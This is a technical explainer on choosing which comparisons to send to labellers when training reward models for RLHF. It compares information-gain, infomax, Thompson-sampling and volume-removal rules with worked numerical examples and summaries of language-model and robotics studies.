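# Information-gain exploration for learning reward models from human or LLM feedback

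## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement, and returns a number for how good it is. Developers use one when nobody can write a formula for "good" but people can tell which of two outputs is better. They collect these judgements, train the network to score the preferred outputs higher, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. When the judges are people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), its early uses were in control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

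Judgements take time and money to collect, and some are much more informative than others. A comparison may resolve an uncertainty that affects hundreds of later scores, or it may only confirm what the network already predicts. Information-gain methods try to estimate which is more likely before requesting a judgement.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the usual method, using Atari games and simulated robots. Its system runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts and produces trajectories (records of its observations and actions), while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase predicted reward. In the second, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.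 In the third, the reward network trains on all the answers collected so far, and the policy then trains on its updated predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of judging was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

For language models, a query consists of a prompt and two responses. In the experiments in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), the system sends out 32 queries, receives 32 binary answers, updates its reward model and uses the updated model to choose the next 32 pairs. The procedure that decides what to ask next is called a selection rule. Ordinary RLHF mostly omits this rule and samples both responses from the language model without using the reward model.

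The policy is then trained to increase the learned reward while staying close to a reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy would soon produce outputs unlike them.

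### Turning choices into scores

A labeller, meaning whoever answers the queries, returns a choice, whereas the reward model has to return a number. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To compare two trajectory clips, they add up the predicted rewards over each clip and put the two sums into the formula. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences in simulated control, does the same.

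Fitting the network means choosing weights that make the labellers' answers as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is −ln P(the answer given). Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, so that it predicts A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores equals the probability that the model had assigned to the other answer. This is 0.27 if the labeller picks A and 0.73 if the labeller picks B, so the unexpected answer has nearly three times as strong an effect on the gap. An answer that the model had predicted with 99% confidence has very little effect.

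The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. This matters for measuring uncertainty, because several reward models can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores if their zero points differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls scores towards zero, and describes this step as often overlooked in practice.

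### What one answer can teach

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and it carries a full bit only if both outputs were equally likely to be chosen.

The time and money needed to get that bit vary a good deal. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per pair of clips. Text takes longer. For the training data of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, each human judgement took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference higher, at $1 to more than $10, compared with less than a cent for one from an AI model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that human judgements are especially expensive in expert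 fields and in languages or domains with little data. The case for choosing queries carefully is thus strongest where only a person, or only a specialist, can answer, because labels are no longer clearly the scarce resource where a cheap AI judge is good enough.

Collecting more comparisons is a poor substitute for choosing them well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial human-checked set brought almost no improvement, although curation in that paper included cleaning up labels as well as selecting pairs.

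Much of what a labeller returns is also noise. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a remark about drinking water is negative or positive in sentiment. If the two candidate responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a labeller could pick either, and the choice would reveal almost nothing about what people want. This randomness is label noise, called aleatoric uncertainty in the statistical literature, and it would remain even if the rewards were known exactly. Another pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", differs in substance, but at the start of training the reward model has no good basis for scoring one above the other. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which a labeller's answer can reduce.

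Put numbers on it. For two equally good responses, every reward model that fits the data so far predicts 50%. For two responses unlike anything in the data, imagine that half of the reward models that fit give A 95% and the other half give A 5%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so on the surface the pairs look alike. But an answer to the first query leaves every candidate model exactly as plausible as before. An answer to the second shifts the odds between the two camps from even to 19 to 1. *RewardUQ* gives the general identity:

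uncertainty about the answer = information about the reward model + expected label noise.

Each pair's total is 1 bit. The information gain is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second, which leaves 1 bit and 0.29 bits respectively.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for label errors, but makes them less likely as the gap in rewards grows. People also make mistakes on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap.

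### Estimating what the reward model has not learned

To separate those two pairs a system needs some record of which reward models remain plausible. There are three common arrangements.

A point estimate is a single reward model that gives each output one score, with no indication of how far off the score may be. Standard RLHF uses a point estimate, which would predict 50% for both pairs above and could not distinguish them.

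An ensemble is a set of reward models, or of small output heads on one shared network, that start from different random weights and learn from the same kind of data. The average of their predictions is used as the score, and the spread is used to measure epistemic uncertainty, because the members tend to agree where answers are plentiful and differ where they are few.

A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over all settings of the reward model's weights. It starts from a prior and raises the probability of settings that fit the answers well. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for a large network, so practitioners often treat only the last layer as uncertain and approximate its posterior with a bell curve around the best-fitting weights (the Laplace approximation).

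None of these is reliably the best. *RewardUQ* compared three ensemble-like methods and a Bayesian last layer on base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though it tested the methods that need more compute only up to 4 billion. The ranking changed with the training data and model size. The model's earlier training mattered more. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When a selection rule performs poorly, the cause may therefore be the uncertainty estimate it relies on.

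Uncertainty estimates also serve two purposes that are both called "exploration", and the literature does not always distinguish them. One is choosing which existing outputs to compare, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do when they draw 100 responses from a fixed language model and send two to the labeller. The other is getting the policy to produce outputs worth comparing, typically by adding a bonus to its reward for outputs whose reward is uncertain. Most work on information gain in reward learning concerns the choice among existing outputs, but that choice is limited by the outputs available. Asghari and colleagues generate candidates by sampling each token (a word or part of one) from the five most likely, because a model that always takes the most likely token gives the same response to a prompt every time.

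### Who answers the queries

The labeller can be a person, an LLM judge (a large language model instructed to assess responses) or a simulated labeller, which is a stored reward function or a large reward model that stands in for people. Christiano and colleagues used both contractors and an error-free simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true game or task reward. Melikidze and colleagues used an LLM judge that rated each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the response with the higher average rating was preferred.

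Most experiments that compare selection rules use simulated labellers, largely because human labels are expensive. Five runs of one rule at 40,000 queries each, roughly the scale at which Dwaracherla and colleagues worked, would require 200,000 answers and cost $200,000 at the bottom of Lambert's price range.

Their simulator is a reward model built on Gemini Pro and trained on real human preferences. It is far larger than Gemini Nano, the model whose responses it compares. On held-out human comparisons, its choices matched people's 75.5% of the time for helpfulness. It is also noisy by design. When a question is repeated, it gives the same answer only about 62% of the time on average, which the team interprets as imitating a pool of people with different tastes. If the labeller picks A with probability p, the noise in its answer is at least 4p(1−p) bits, which averages 0.76 given the 62%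 figure. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so the average answer can carry no more than about a quarter of a bit about the rewards.

Asghari and colleagues follow the same plan with a Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model and a nine-billion-parameter policy. They argue that using a simulator much more complex than the learner makes the results more likely to apply to people. This is reasonable as far as complexity is concerned, but both simulators generate their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumes, and human errors may not follow it.

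### Measures of success

The most direct test of a reward model is held-out preference accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training for which the model scores the preferred output higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Label noise keeps the best achievable accuracy below 100%. If labellers split 75 to 25 on every pair, even a model that predicted the exact preference probabilities would be right only 75% of the time.

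Benchmarks replace the noisy labels with checked answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. In five domains, the reward model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several equally valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model ranks all of them above the wrong answers without strongly favouring one.

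A good benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark and results from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. The correlation was much weaker when they trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because they had been trained from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, even when both models came from the same base model. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation with RLHF results among the best reward models. A selection rule that raises accuracy by a few points may therefore not improve the policy.

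Win rate looks at the responses themselves. It is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's, and 50% means no improvement. Dwaracherla and colleagues compute it without training a policy at all, by letting the reward model pick the best of 100 responses, while Asghari and colleagues train the policy and compare it with its starting point. In both cases the simulated labeller that answered the queries also decides the wins, so the figure measures how well the system has learned that labeller's preferences. (The term is slippery: *RewardUQ* uses "win rate" for held-out preference accuracy.)

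Some researchers evaluate the collected comparisons by how well a policy performs after training on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Melikidze and colleagues used the same comparisons to train a new reward model, which they scored on RewardBench 2, and a DPO policy, which they tested on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat quality.

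## How each rule chooses the next comparison

Selection rules differ mostly in their criteria for a good comparison. An information-gain rule picks the comparison whose answer would rule out as many reward models as possible. Thompson sampling picks two responses that could each be the best available, and some newer rules are designed to pick a pair in which one response is much better than the other. Given the same four candidate responses, these rules choose different pairs.

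### Information gain

MacKay (1992) set out the idea for Bayesian learners in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*: before taking a measurement, work out how informative each possible measurement should be on average, and use that to choose. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a two-way choice in which one option has probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

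This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99.

Write θ for the unknown reward model and y for the labeller's answer to a particular query. The information gain is the entropy of θ now, minus the entropy that should remain on average once the answer is in:

information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)].

Computing information gain in this form is impractical. With 100 candidate responses there are 4,950 possible pairs and two possible answers to each, so a system would have to update its distribution over the reward model's weights 9,900 times to choose one query. After each update it would have to compute the entropy of that distribution, which covers thousands or millions of weights.

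Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by turning the formula round. The joint uncertainty about θ and y is the same whichever of them comes first:

H(θ) + E[H(y | θ)] = H(y) + E[H(θ | y)].

Moving one term from each side to the other gives

H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)] = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)].

The left side is the information gain. The right side uses only the entropy of a two-valued answer and can be computed without updating on answers that nobody has given yet. H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, and E[H(y | θ)] is the expected label noise, as in the identity from *RewardUQ*. A good query therefore has an answer that the system can't predict but that each plausible reward model predicts confidently. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

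To use it with a neural network, a system needs a sample of M plausible reward models, either draws from a posterior or members of an ensemble. It then does the following for each candidate pair:

1. Compute the probability p_m that the labeller picks response A, according to each reward model m.
2. Average these probabilities to get p̄, and compute h(p̄).
3. Compute h(p_m) for each model separately, and average the results.
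4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

The labeller gets the pair with the largest difference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent formula for robot trajectories, with reward models that are weighted sums of a few features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies it to neural networks, with M = 5 when the reward models are an ensemble and M = 100 when they are posterior samples. Scoring each pair requires computing M probabilities, which is the same order of computation as for volume removal, an older rule in robotics. Information gain has the advantage of giving two identical trajectories its lowest score, whereas volume removal gives them its highest.

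If the sample contains two equally plausible reward models and both give A a 50% chance, both terms are 1 bit and the information gain is 0. If one model gives A 90% and the other gives it 10%, h(p̄) is still 1 bit, but each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

A comparison can also be informative when the models agree on the winner. Suppose one model gives A a 99% chance of winning and the other gives it 60%. The average is 79.5%, which has an entropy of 0.73 bits. The expected noise is 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.21 bits. Most of that gain comes from the less likely answer, B. If the labeller picks A, the odds move only to 1.65 to 1 in favour of the confident model, whereas picking B, which should happen about one time in five, moves them to 40 to 1 against it.

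### Simpler measures of uncertainty

Maximum entropy sampling, an older approach, omits the second term and selects the pair whose answer is least predictable. Houlsby and colleagues explain why this works in some problems but fails in this one. If every measurement were equally noisy, the second term would be constant and omitting it would not change which pair is chosen. With preferences, the noise varies from pair to pair and is greatest for ties, so the rule scores pairs of equally good responses highest, no matter how many answers have been collected.

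The same fault appears in other parts of reinforcement learning. Some agents receive a bonus for visiting states where their predictions turn out wrong. In a noisy environment, they can keep collecting this bonus in places they already understand. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) describe this problem in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and prove that a bonus based on information gain falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

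The variance of the answer can be a reasonable guide to how often to repeat a comparison. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) divides a labelling budget among pairs drawn from a fixed set of options, in proportion to the variance m(1 − m), where m is the probability that the first option wins. A pair at 90% needs few comparisons to establish the winner, and a pair near 50% needs many. For a reward model trained on pairs that are mostly compared only once, the same weights would concentrate the budget on near-ties.

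Committee votes are simple to count, but they have the opposite defect because they ignore how confident each model is. Each reward model votes for the response it scores higher, and the system asks about the pair with the most evenly split vote. Zhou and Biyik define ensemble disagreement as the variance of the predicted label across the ensemble, and trace its use with neural networks to Christiano and colleagues. If two models give the first response a 51% and a 49% chance of being preferred, their votes split as evenly as they would at 99% and 1%. At 99% and 60%, their votes don't split at all, although the expected information gain from asking is 0.21 bits.

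The rule that several papers call infomax uses the variance of the predicted probabilities across reward models. It gives zero to a pair that every model puts at 50%, so it passes the main test. However, variance only approximates information. Suppose two reward models give probabilities of 63% and 37% for one pair, and 99% and 75% for another. Infomax chooses the first pair because its variance is higher (0.017 versus 0.014), but an exact rule would choose the second because it gives more information (0.11 bits versus 0.05).

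A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. When the models' predictions lie close together,

information gain ≈ variance / (1.39 × p̄(1 − p̄)).

The exact measure divides by the noise in the answer. Infomax doesn't, so it undervalues pairs in which one response is the clear favourite, where a surprising answer would be strong evidence. How much this matters depends on whether surprising answers really are strong evidence. If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same two pairs are worth 0.04 and 0.06 bits, a much smaller gap. Exact information gain is correct only if its assumptions about human error hold, and using variance may be a modest safeguard when those assumptions are too optimistic.

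### Which papers measure what

Bıyık et al. and Zhou and Biyik compute the quantity above, which is formally called mutual information. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. use the variance of the predicted preference. Melikidze et al. also have a rule named InfoMax, but it measures the width of a confidence interval, and the two measures can give very different results.

This version of InfoMax first computes an upper and a lower bound on each response's score, which are the ensemble's mean score plus and minus β standard deviations, where β is a setting. It computes the highest plausible chance that A beats B from A's upper bound and B's lower bound, and the lowest from A's lower bound and B's upper bound. It then picks the pair with the largest difference between these two chances.

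This rule bounds each score separately, but the scores for two responses often rise and fall together. Suppose one reward model scores them 2 and 1 and another scores them −2 and −3. Both models give the first response a 73% chance of winning, so the answer gives no information about which model is right. With β = 1, however, the bounds allow anything from 5% to 99%, and the rule would rate this query highly. Separate bounds leave out the covariance between the scores. As Houlsby and colleagues' treatment of preferences shows, the variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance.

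Melikidze and colleagues reduce the problem during training by pulling scores towards zero, as *RewardUQ* does. This is less clearly helpful when, for example, one member scores all long responses higher than another member does. The long responses share that shift, but the members still disagree about how long responses compare with the rest.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) also uses a confidence width but applies it to the difference between two responses. Its reward model is a weighted sum of features. The rule subtracts one response's features from the other's, which cancels any they share, and measures how uncertain the weights are in the resulting direction. It also searches over prompts and selects the most uncertain pair across all of them. Most of the language-model rules here choose only the responses, and Asghari and colleagues list choosing prompts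 as future work.

### When sampling is unnecessary, and what greedy choice costs

For some reward models the information gain has a formula that needs no sampling. Houlsby and colleagues derive one for Gaussian processes, a type of model in which the uncertainty about any reward gap is approximately a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. They replace the Bradley–Terry curve with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, which has a similar shape. The information gain in bits is then close to

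h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − (C / √(σ² + C²)) exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))),

with C = √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04. With σ fixed at 1, a pair with an expected gap of 0 is worth 0.28 bits and a pair with an expected gap of 2 is worth 0.12. The same uncertainty about rewards teaches less when the winner is already fairly clear.

The formula is accurate, but the bell curve is less so. In Houlsby and colleagues' tests, the approximation in the last step added an error of 0.16%. Fitting the bell curve raised the error to 7.5% with expectation propagation and to 42% with the Laplace approximation. A precise formula for information gain is therefore of limited use if the posterior is poor.

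All these methods also choose one query at a time, without planning later ones. Finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of queries and no sampling error, this greedy approach collects at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many queries. To guarantee 95% of the information, it may need about three times as many. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't estimate the typical loss.

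MacKay pointed out a more serious weakness in 1992. The calculation assumes that the true model is among those under consideration. If every member of an ensemble has learned to score long responses higher, they will all rank a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one. The estimated information gain will then be close to zero, and the system will not request the comparison that would expose the mistake. Language-model experiments are vulnerable to this because the ensemble members are often small heads on one shared network and can use only that network's features.

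### Four responses and two reward models

To compare the rules, suppose a prompt has four candidate responses and two reward models are equally plausible. Model 1 scores the responses 3, 2.5, −4 and −2. Model 2 scores them 3, 3.5, 0 and −2. Both models score responses 1 and 2 far above 3 and 4, but they rank responses 1 and 2 in opposite orders, and do the same with 3 and 4.

| Pair | Chance that the first wins, model 1 | Chance that the first wins, model 2 | Variance | Information (bits) |
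|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 3 | 99.9% | 95% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 4 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 99.8% | 97% | <0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 4 | 98.9% | 99.6% | <0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 and 4 | 12% | 88% | 0.145 | 0.47 |

Exact information gain and both versions of infomax choose responses 3 and 4. A committee vote ties this pair with responses 1 and 2, because the models split evenly on both pairs. A rule that measured uncertainty in the reward gap, without converting the gap to a preference, would score responses 1 and 3 the same as responses 3 and 4, because the gap varies by the same amount in both pairs, even though both models give response 1 at least a 95% chance of beating response 3.

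**Infomax.** In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, the reward model is an epistemic neural network (ENN), a network with an extra random input that selects one of many plausible reward functions. In their experiments the input simply picks one of ten small heads. For each prompt the algorithm:

1. samples 100 responses from the language model;
2. draws 30 values of the random input, and scores every response under each;
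3. turns the scores into a predicted preference for every pair under each draw;
4. returns the pair whose predicted preference has the largest variance across draws.

This takes 4,950 × 30, or 148,500, predicted preferences per query. As there are only ten heads, most of the 30 draws are repeats, and using each head once would give nearly the same result for a third of the work. Asghari and colleagues do it that way, with 16 responses and 100 heads, which makes 12,000 predictions. (Anyone implementing the earlier algorithm should note that its printed pseudocode divides one raw reward by the sum of two. Rewards can be negative, so that ratio need not be a probability, and the paper's own training loss uses exponentials, as Bradley–Terry requires.)

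Dwaracherla and colleagues see a possible drawback in infomax, which favors information about rewards whether or not it helps to find the best response. Infomax can use queries to refine the score of a response that earlier answers already showed to be poor. Choosing responses 3 and 4 looks like an example, since no user should receive either.

In this example, however, infomax would find the best response faster. There are only two candidate models, and each also predicts which of 1 and 2 is better, so an answer about 3 and 4 is evidence about 1 and 2 as well. That answer shifts the odds between the models to 7.4 to 1, while comparing 1 and 2 directly shifts them only to 1.65 to 1. The objection holds if the models' disagreement about 3 and 4 is unrelated to their disagreement about 1 and 2. If two more models are added, so that each prediction about the good responses occurs with each prediction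 about the poor ones, the answer about 3 and 4 still provides 0.47 bits, but none of that information helps choose between 1 and 2. How much feedback infomax wastes therefore depends on how far what is learned from poor responses applies to good ones, which depends on the network and its data.

Houlsby and colleagues see it as partly an advantage that information gain ignores the final task. A rule that minimises expected mistakes requires knowledge of what the model will be used for and which cases it will meet, which information gain does not, and it usually takes a lot of computation. They also describe an intermediate option, averaging over the parts of the model that don't matter and seeking information only about the rest. In reward learning, the part that matters could be which policy is best.

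**Boltzmann exploration.** This rule needs only a point estimate. Dwaracherla and colleagues' version samples 100 responses, scores each once, and draws two different responses with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the score and τ is a temperature. At a very high temperature, the choice is effectively uniformly random. At a low temperature, the rule nearly always picks the two highest-scoring responses.

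Suppose the point estimate lies halfway between the two models, with scores of 3, 3, −2 and −2. The rule picks responses 1 and 2 98% of the time at τ = 1 and 28% of the time at τ = 10, compared with 17% for purely random choice. It picks them because their scores are high, and would still do so if the better one were already known. A response that the point estimate wrongly scores low has only a small chance of being picked again, which comes from the temperature.

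**Double Thompson sampling.** Here the system picks each response by acting as if one randomly drawn reward model were correct. The steps are:

1. Sample 100 responses.
2. Draw one head at random, and take the response that it scores highest.
3. Draw another head, and take its highest-scoring response.
4. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 3, up to 30 times. If they still match, choose the second response at random.

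Model 1 ranks response 1 first and model 2 ranks response 2 first, so the rule compares those two. Their comparison gives only 0.04 bits of information, but all of it concerns the choice that matters to a user who wants the best answer. The rule never selects responses 3 or 4, however uncertain their scores are, because neither model ranks them first.

Each draw requires one score per response, so a query can take as few as 200 scores and needs no table of pairs. The retries also make the rule good at finding disagreement between heads. If nine out of ten heads score one response highest and the tenth scores another highest, 30 draws will include the tenth head 96% of the time. Once all ten heads score the same response highest, though, the rule pairs it with a random response, and the result of that comparison will often be easy to predict.

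The method comes from a different setting. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) studies a system that repeatedly compares a fixed set of K options, such as ways of ranking search results. The algorithm has no reward model. It counts how often each option in a pair has won and uses the counts to form a probability distribution over the true chance of winning. It draws one value for every pair and picks the option that beats the most others in that draw. It then makes a fresh draw to find the strongest opponent for that option. It uses confidence bounds to rule out first choices that are unlikely to be the overall winner, and opponents that almost certainly beat the first choice.

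Counts of past comparisons are useless for language models, because each new prompt brings 100 new responses that have never been compared. Dwaracherla and colleagues replace the counts with a reward model that can score unseen text, and drop the confidence bounds. They also rule out comparing a response with itself, which Wu and Liu deliberately allow.

That difference comes from the goal. Wu and Liu minimise regret, the total shortfall in quality of the options that the system shows while it learns. This makes sense for a search engine, whose users see every comparison. Ideally, the system ends up showing the winner against itself, although that comparison teaches it nothing. Wu and Liu prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than K² log T over T comparisons. A laboratory that pays people to judge responses doesn't mind showing them poor ones if the judgments are useful, so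 low regret doesn't guarantee good training data. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) adds that when several options tie for first place, the basic algorithm tends to explore all of them, so its regret grows with their number. The same may happen with a prompt that has many equally good answers.

Melikidze and colleagues also use double Thompson sampling, but they draw each response's score separately, at random between its lower and upper bounds, instead of taking all the scores from one head. In the four-response example this makes no difference, because response 3 can never score above 0. In general, though, separate draws don't account for the tendency of similar responses' scores to rise and fall together, and neither does their InfoMax. They also test a related rule, MaxMinLCB, which first picks the response with the best worst-case chance of beating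 any opponent, then the opponent against which that chance is lowest. In the example, it also compares responses 1 and 2.

**Double reverse Thompson sampling.** Melikidze and colleagues based this rule and the next one on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025), that the difference in quality between two training responses matters more than how good either one is. The system draws a random set of scores and takes the highest-scoring response, then draws a second set and takes the lowest-scoring one. If both draws return the same response, it redraws the second set, and chooses at random as a last resort.

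In the example, the best response is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and the worst is equally likely to be 3 or 4, so each of the four mixed pairs comes up a quarter of the time. None yields more than 0.02 bits, which makes them nearly the least informative queries available, because both models already predict the winner. These pairs are meant to give a policy a clear contrast between good and bad responses, and the uncertainty estimate mainly varies which contrast it gets.

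**DeltaUCB.** The last rule uses bounds instead of random draws. For each ordered pair of responses, it computes the highest plausible chance that the first beats the second, then returns the pair with the largest value. With bounds of one standard deviation either way, response 2 could score as high as 3.5 and response 3 as low as −4, so DeltaUCB pairs them, with a best-case gap of 7.5. This is larger than the gap either model predicts (6.5 for model 1 and 3.5 for model 2) because it combines the most favourable score from each model.

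Melikidze and colleagues write the rule as a search over all pairs. Because a larger gap always means a larger chance of winning, it is enough to find the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound, provided they are different responses. If β were zero, the rule would pick the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. Raising β favours responses whose ensemble scores are uncertain, and these can enter a comparison as either a possible best or a possible worst.

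### What a query costs to choose

For language models, most of the computing goes into generating and reading the candidate responses. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' comparison, random choice needs only two responses per prompt, while every other rule needs 100, each run through the language model once to extract its features. The heads that score these features are small, with two layers of 128 units each. Even the 100 larger heads that Asghari and colleagues use add well under 5% to a nine-billion-parameter model. Melikidze and colleagues generate a response from each of 30 language models for every prompt, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computing. In all these systems the labeller still answers only one comparison per prompt, so the extra computing is used to get better judgements or to need fewer of them.

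With stored robot trajectories, the candidates already exist, but any two can be paired, so 1,000 trajectories make 499,500 possible pairs. The harder part is instead obtaining plausible reward models to score the pairs. Each member of an ensemble needs its own training, so doubling the ensemble size M doubles that work, whereas a posterior that is quick to sample can supply 100 models almost as easily as five.

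## Robot trajectories and small Bayesian reward models

A posterior is quick to sample when the reward model is small, and in the robotics work that first chose preference queries this way it was very small. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out to learn how a person wanted a simulated car to drive by showing pairs of trajectories and asking which was better. Their reward model is a weighted sum of features that the researchers define in advance:

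R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where Φ(ξ) lists the feature values of trajectory ξ and w lists the weights. In the version of the driving task that Bıyık and colleagues used two years later, the features measure how close the car stays to the centre of a lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. Learning the reward model means finding four numbers.

With so few unknowns, Bayesian updating is simple. After each answer, the update multiplies the plausibility of every weight vector by the probability of that answer under those weights. Bıyık and colleagues then draw 100 weight vectors with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves randomly through the space of weights and visits more plausible regions more often. Queries are also easy to construct. Five steering and five acceleration values determine the car's whole trajectory, so an optimiser can design a pair of trajectories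 from scratch instead of picking one from a stored set.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair expected to remove the most "volume" from the space of possible weights. Before a query, the plausibilities of all weight vectors add up to 1. After each is multiplied by the probability that its weight vector gave to the observed answer, they add up to less, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If the weight vectors give option A an average probability of p̄, answer A removes 1 − p̄ and answer B removes p̄. The expected removal is therefore 2p̄(1 − p̄), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p̄ is 1/2.

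In a simulated driving task, this method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't synthesise them. But as Bıyık and colleagues pointed out, volume removal scores two identical trajectories highest. Under the formula, every weight vector gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred, so either answer halves the plausibility of every weight vector. That removes half the volume, the most possible, but provides no information about the reward.

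The expected removal depends only on the average prediction, so for two-way choices volume removal ranks pairs exactly as maximum entropy sampling does, and it also favours ties. According to Bıyık and colleagues, it worked in practice because the optimiser usually missed the global optimum and stopped at one of many local optima, which was often more informative.

In Sadigh's (2017) test with people, described in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, each participant answered ten queries and then rated driving behaviour on a seven-point scale. One trajectory was optimised for the learned weights, one for a slightly altered version of them and one for a heavily altered version. Participants preferred the behaviour from the learned weights, but the weights learned for most of them were very similar, which Sadigh attributed to the features and the simulator. One set of weights for everybody might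 have done about as well, so the study doesn't show that ten queries captured individual taste.

### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues kept the linear reward model but replaced volume removal with mutual information, called information gain in the previous section. They interpreted it as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering, so the rule favours easy questions without a separate term for ease.

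Their example is a household robot that has to learn how fast the user wants it to move. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could answer that question reliably. Suppose that the user's reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the favourite speed, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The user would then pick the worse option 45% of the time, and the answer would give 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 also splits the possibilities in half, so it removes the same volume, but the user would pick the worse option only 7% of the time. The answer would give 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much.

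The experiments used four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, the driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. For each task the team drew 100 true weight vectors at random, simulated a user for each, and selected queries from 500,000 random candidates. They measured progress by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. Alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, and also on the three where the team let an optimiser design the trajectories freely.

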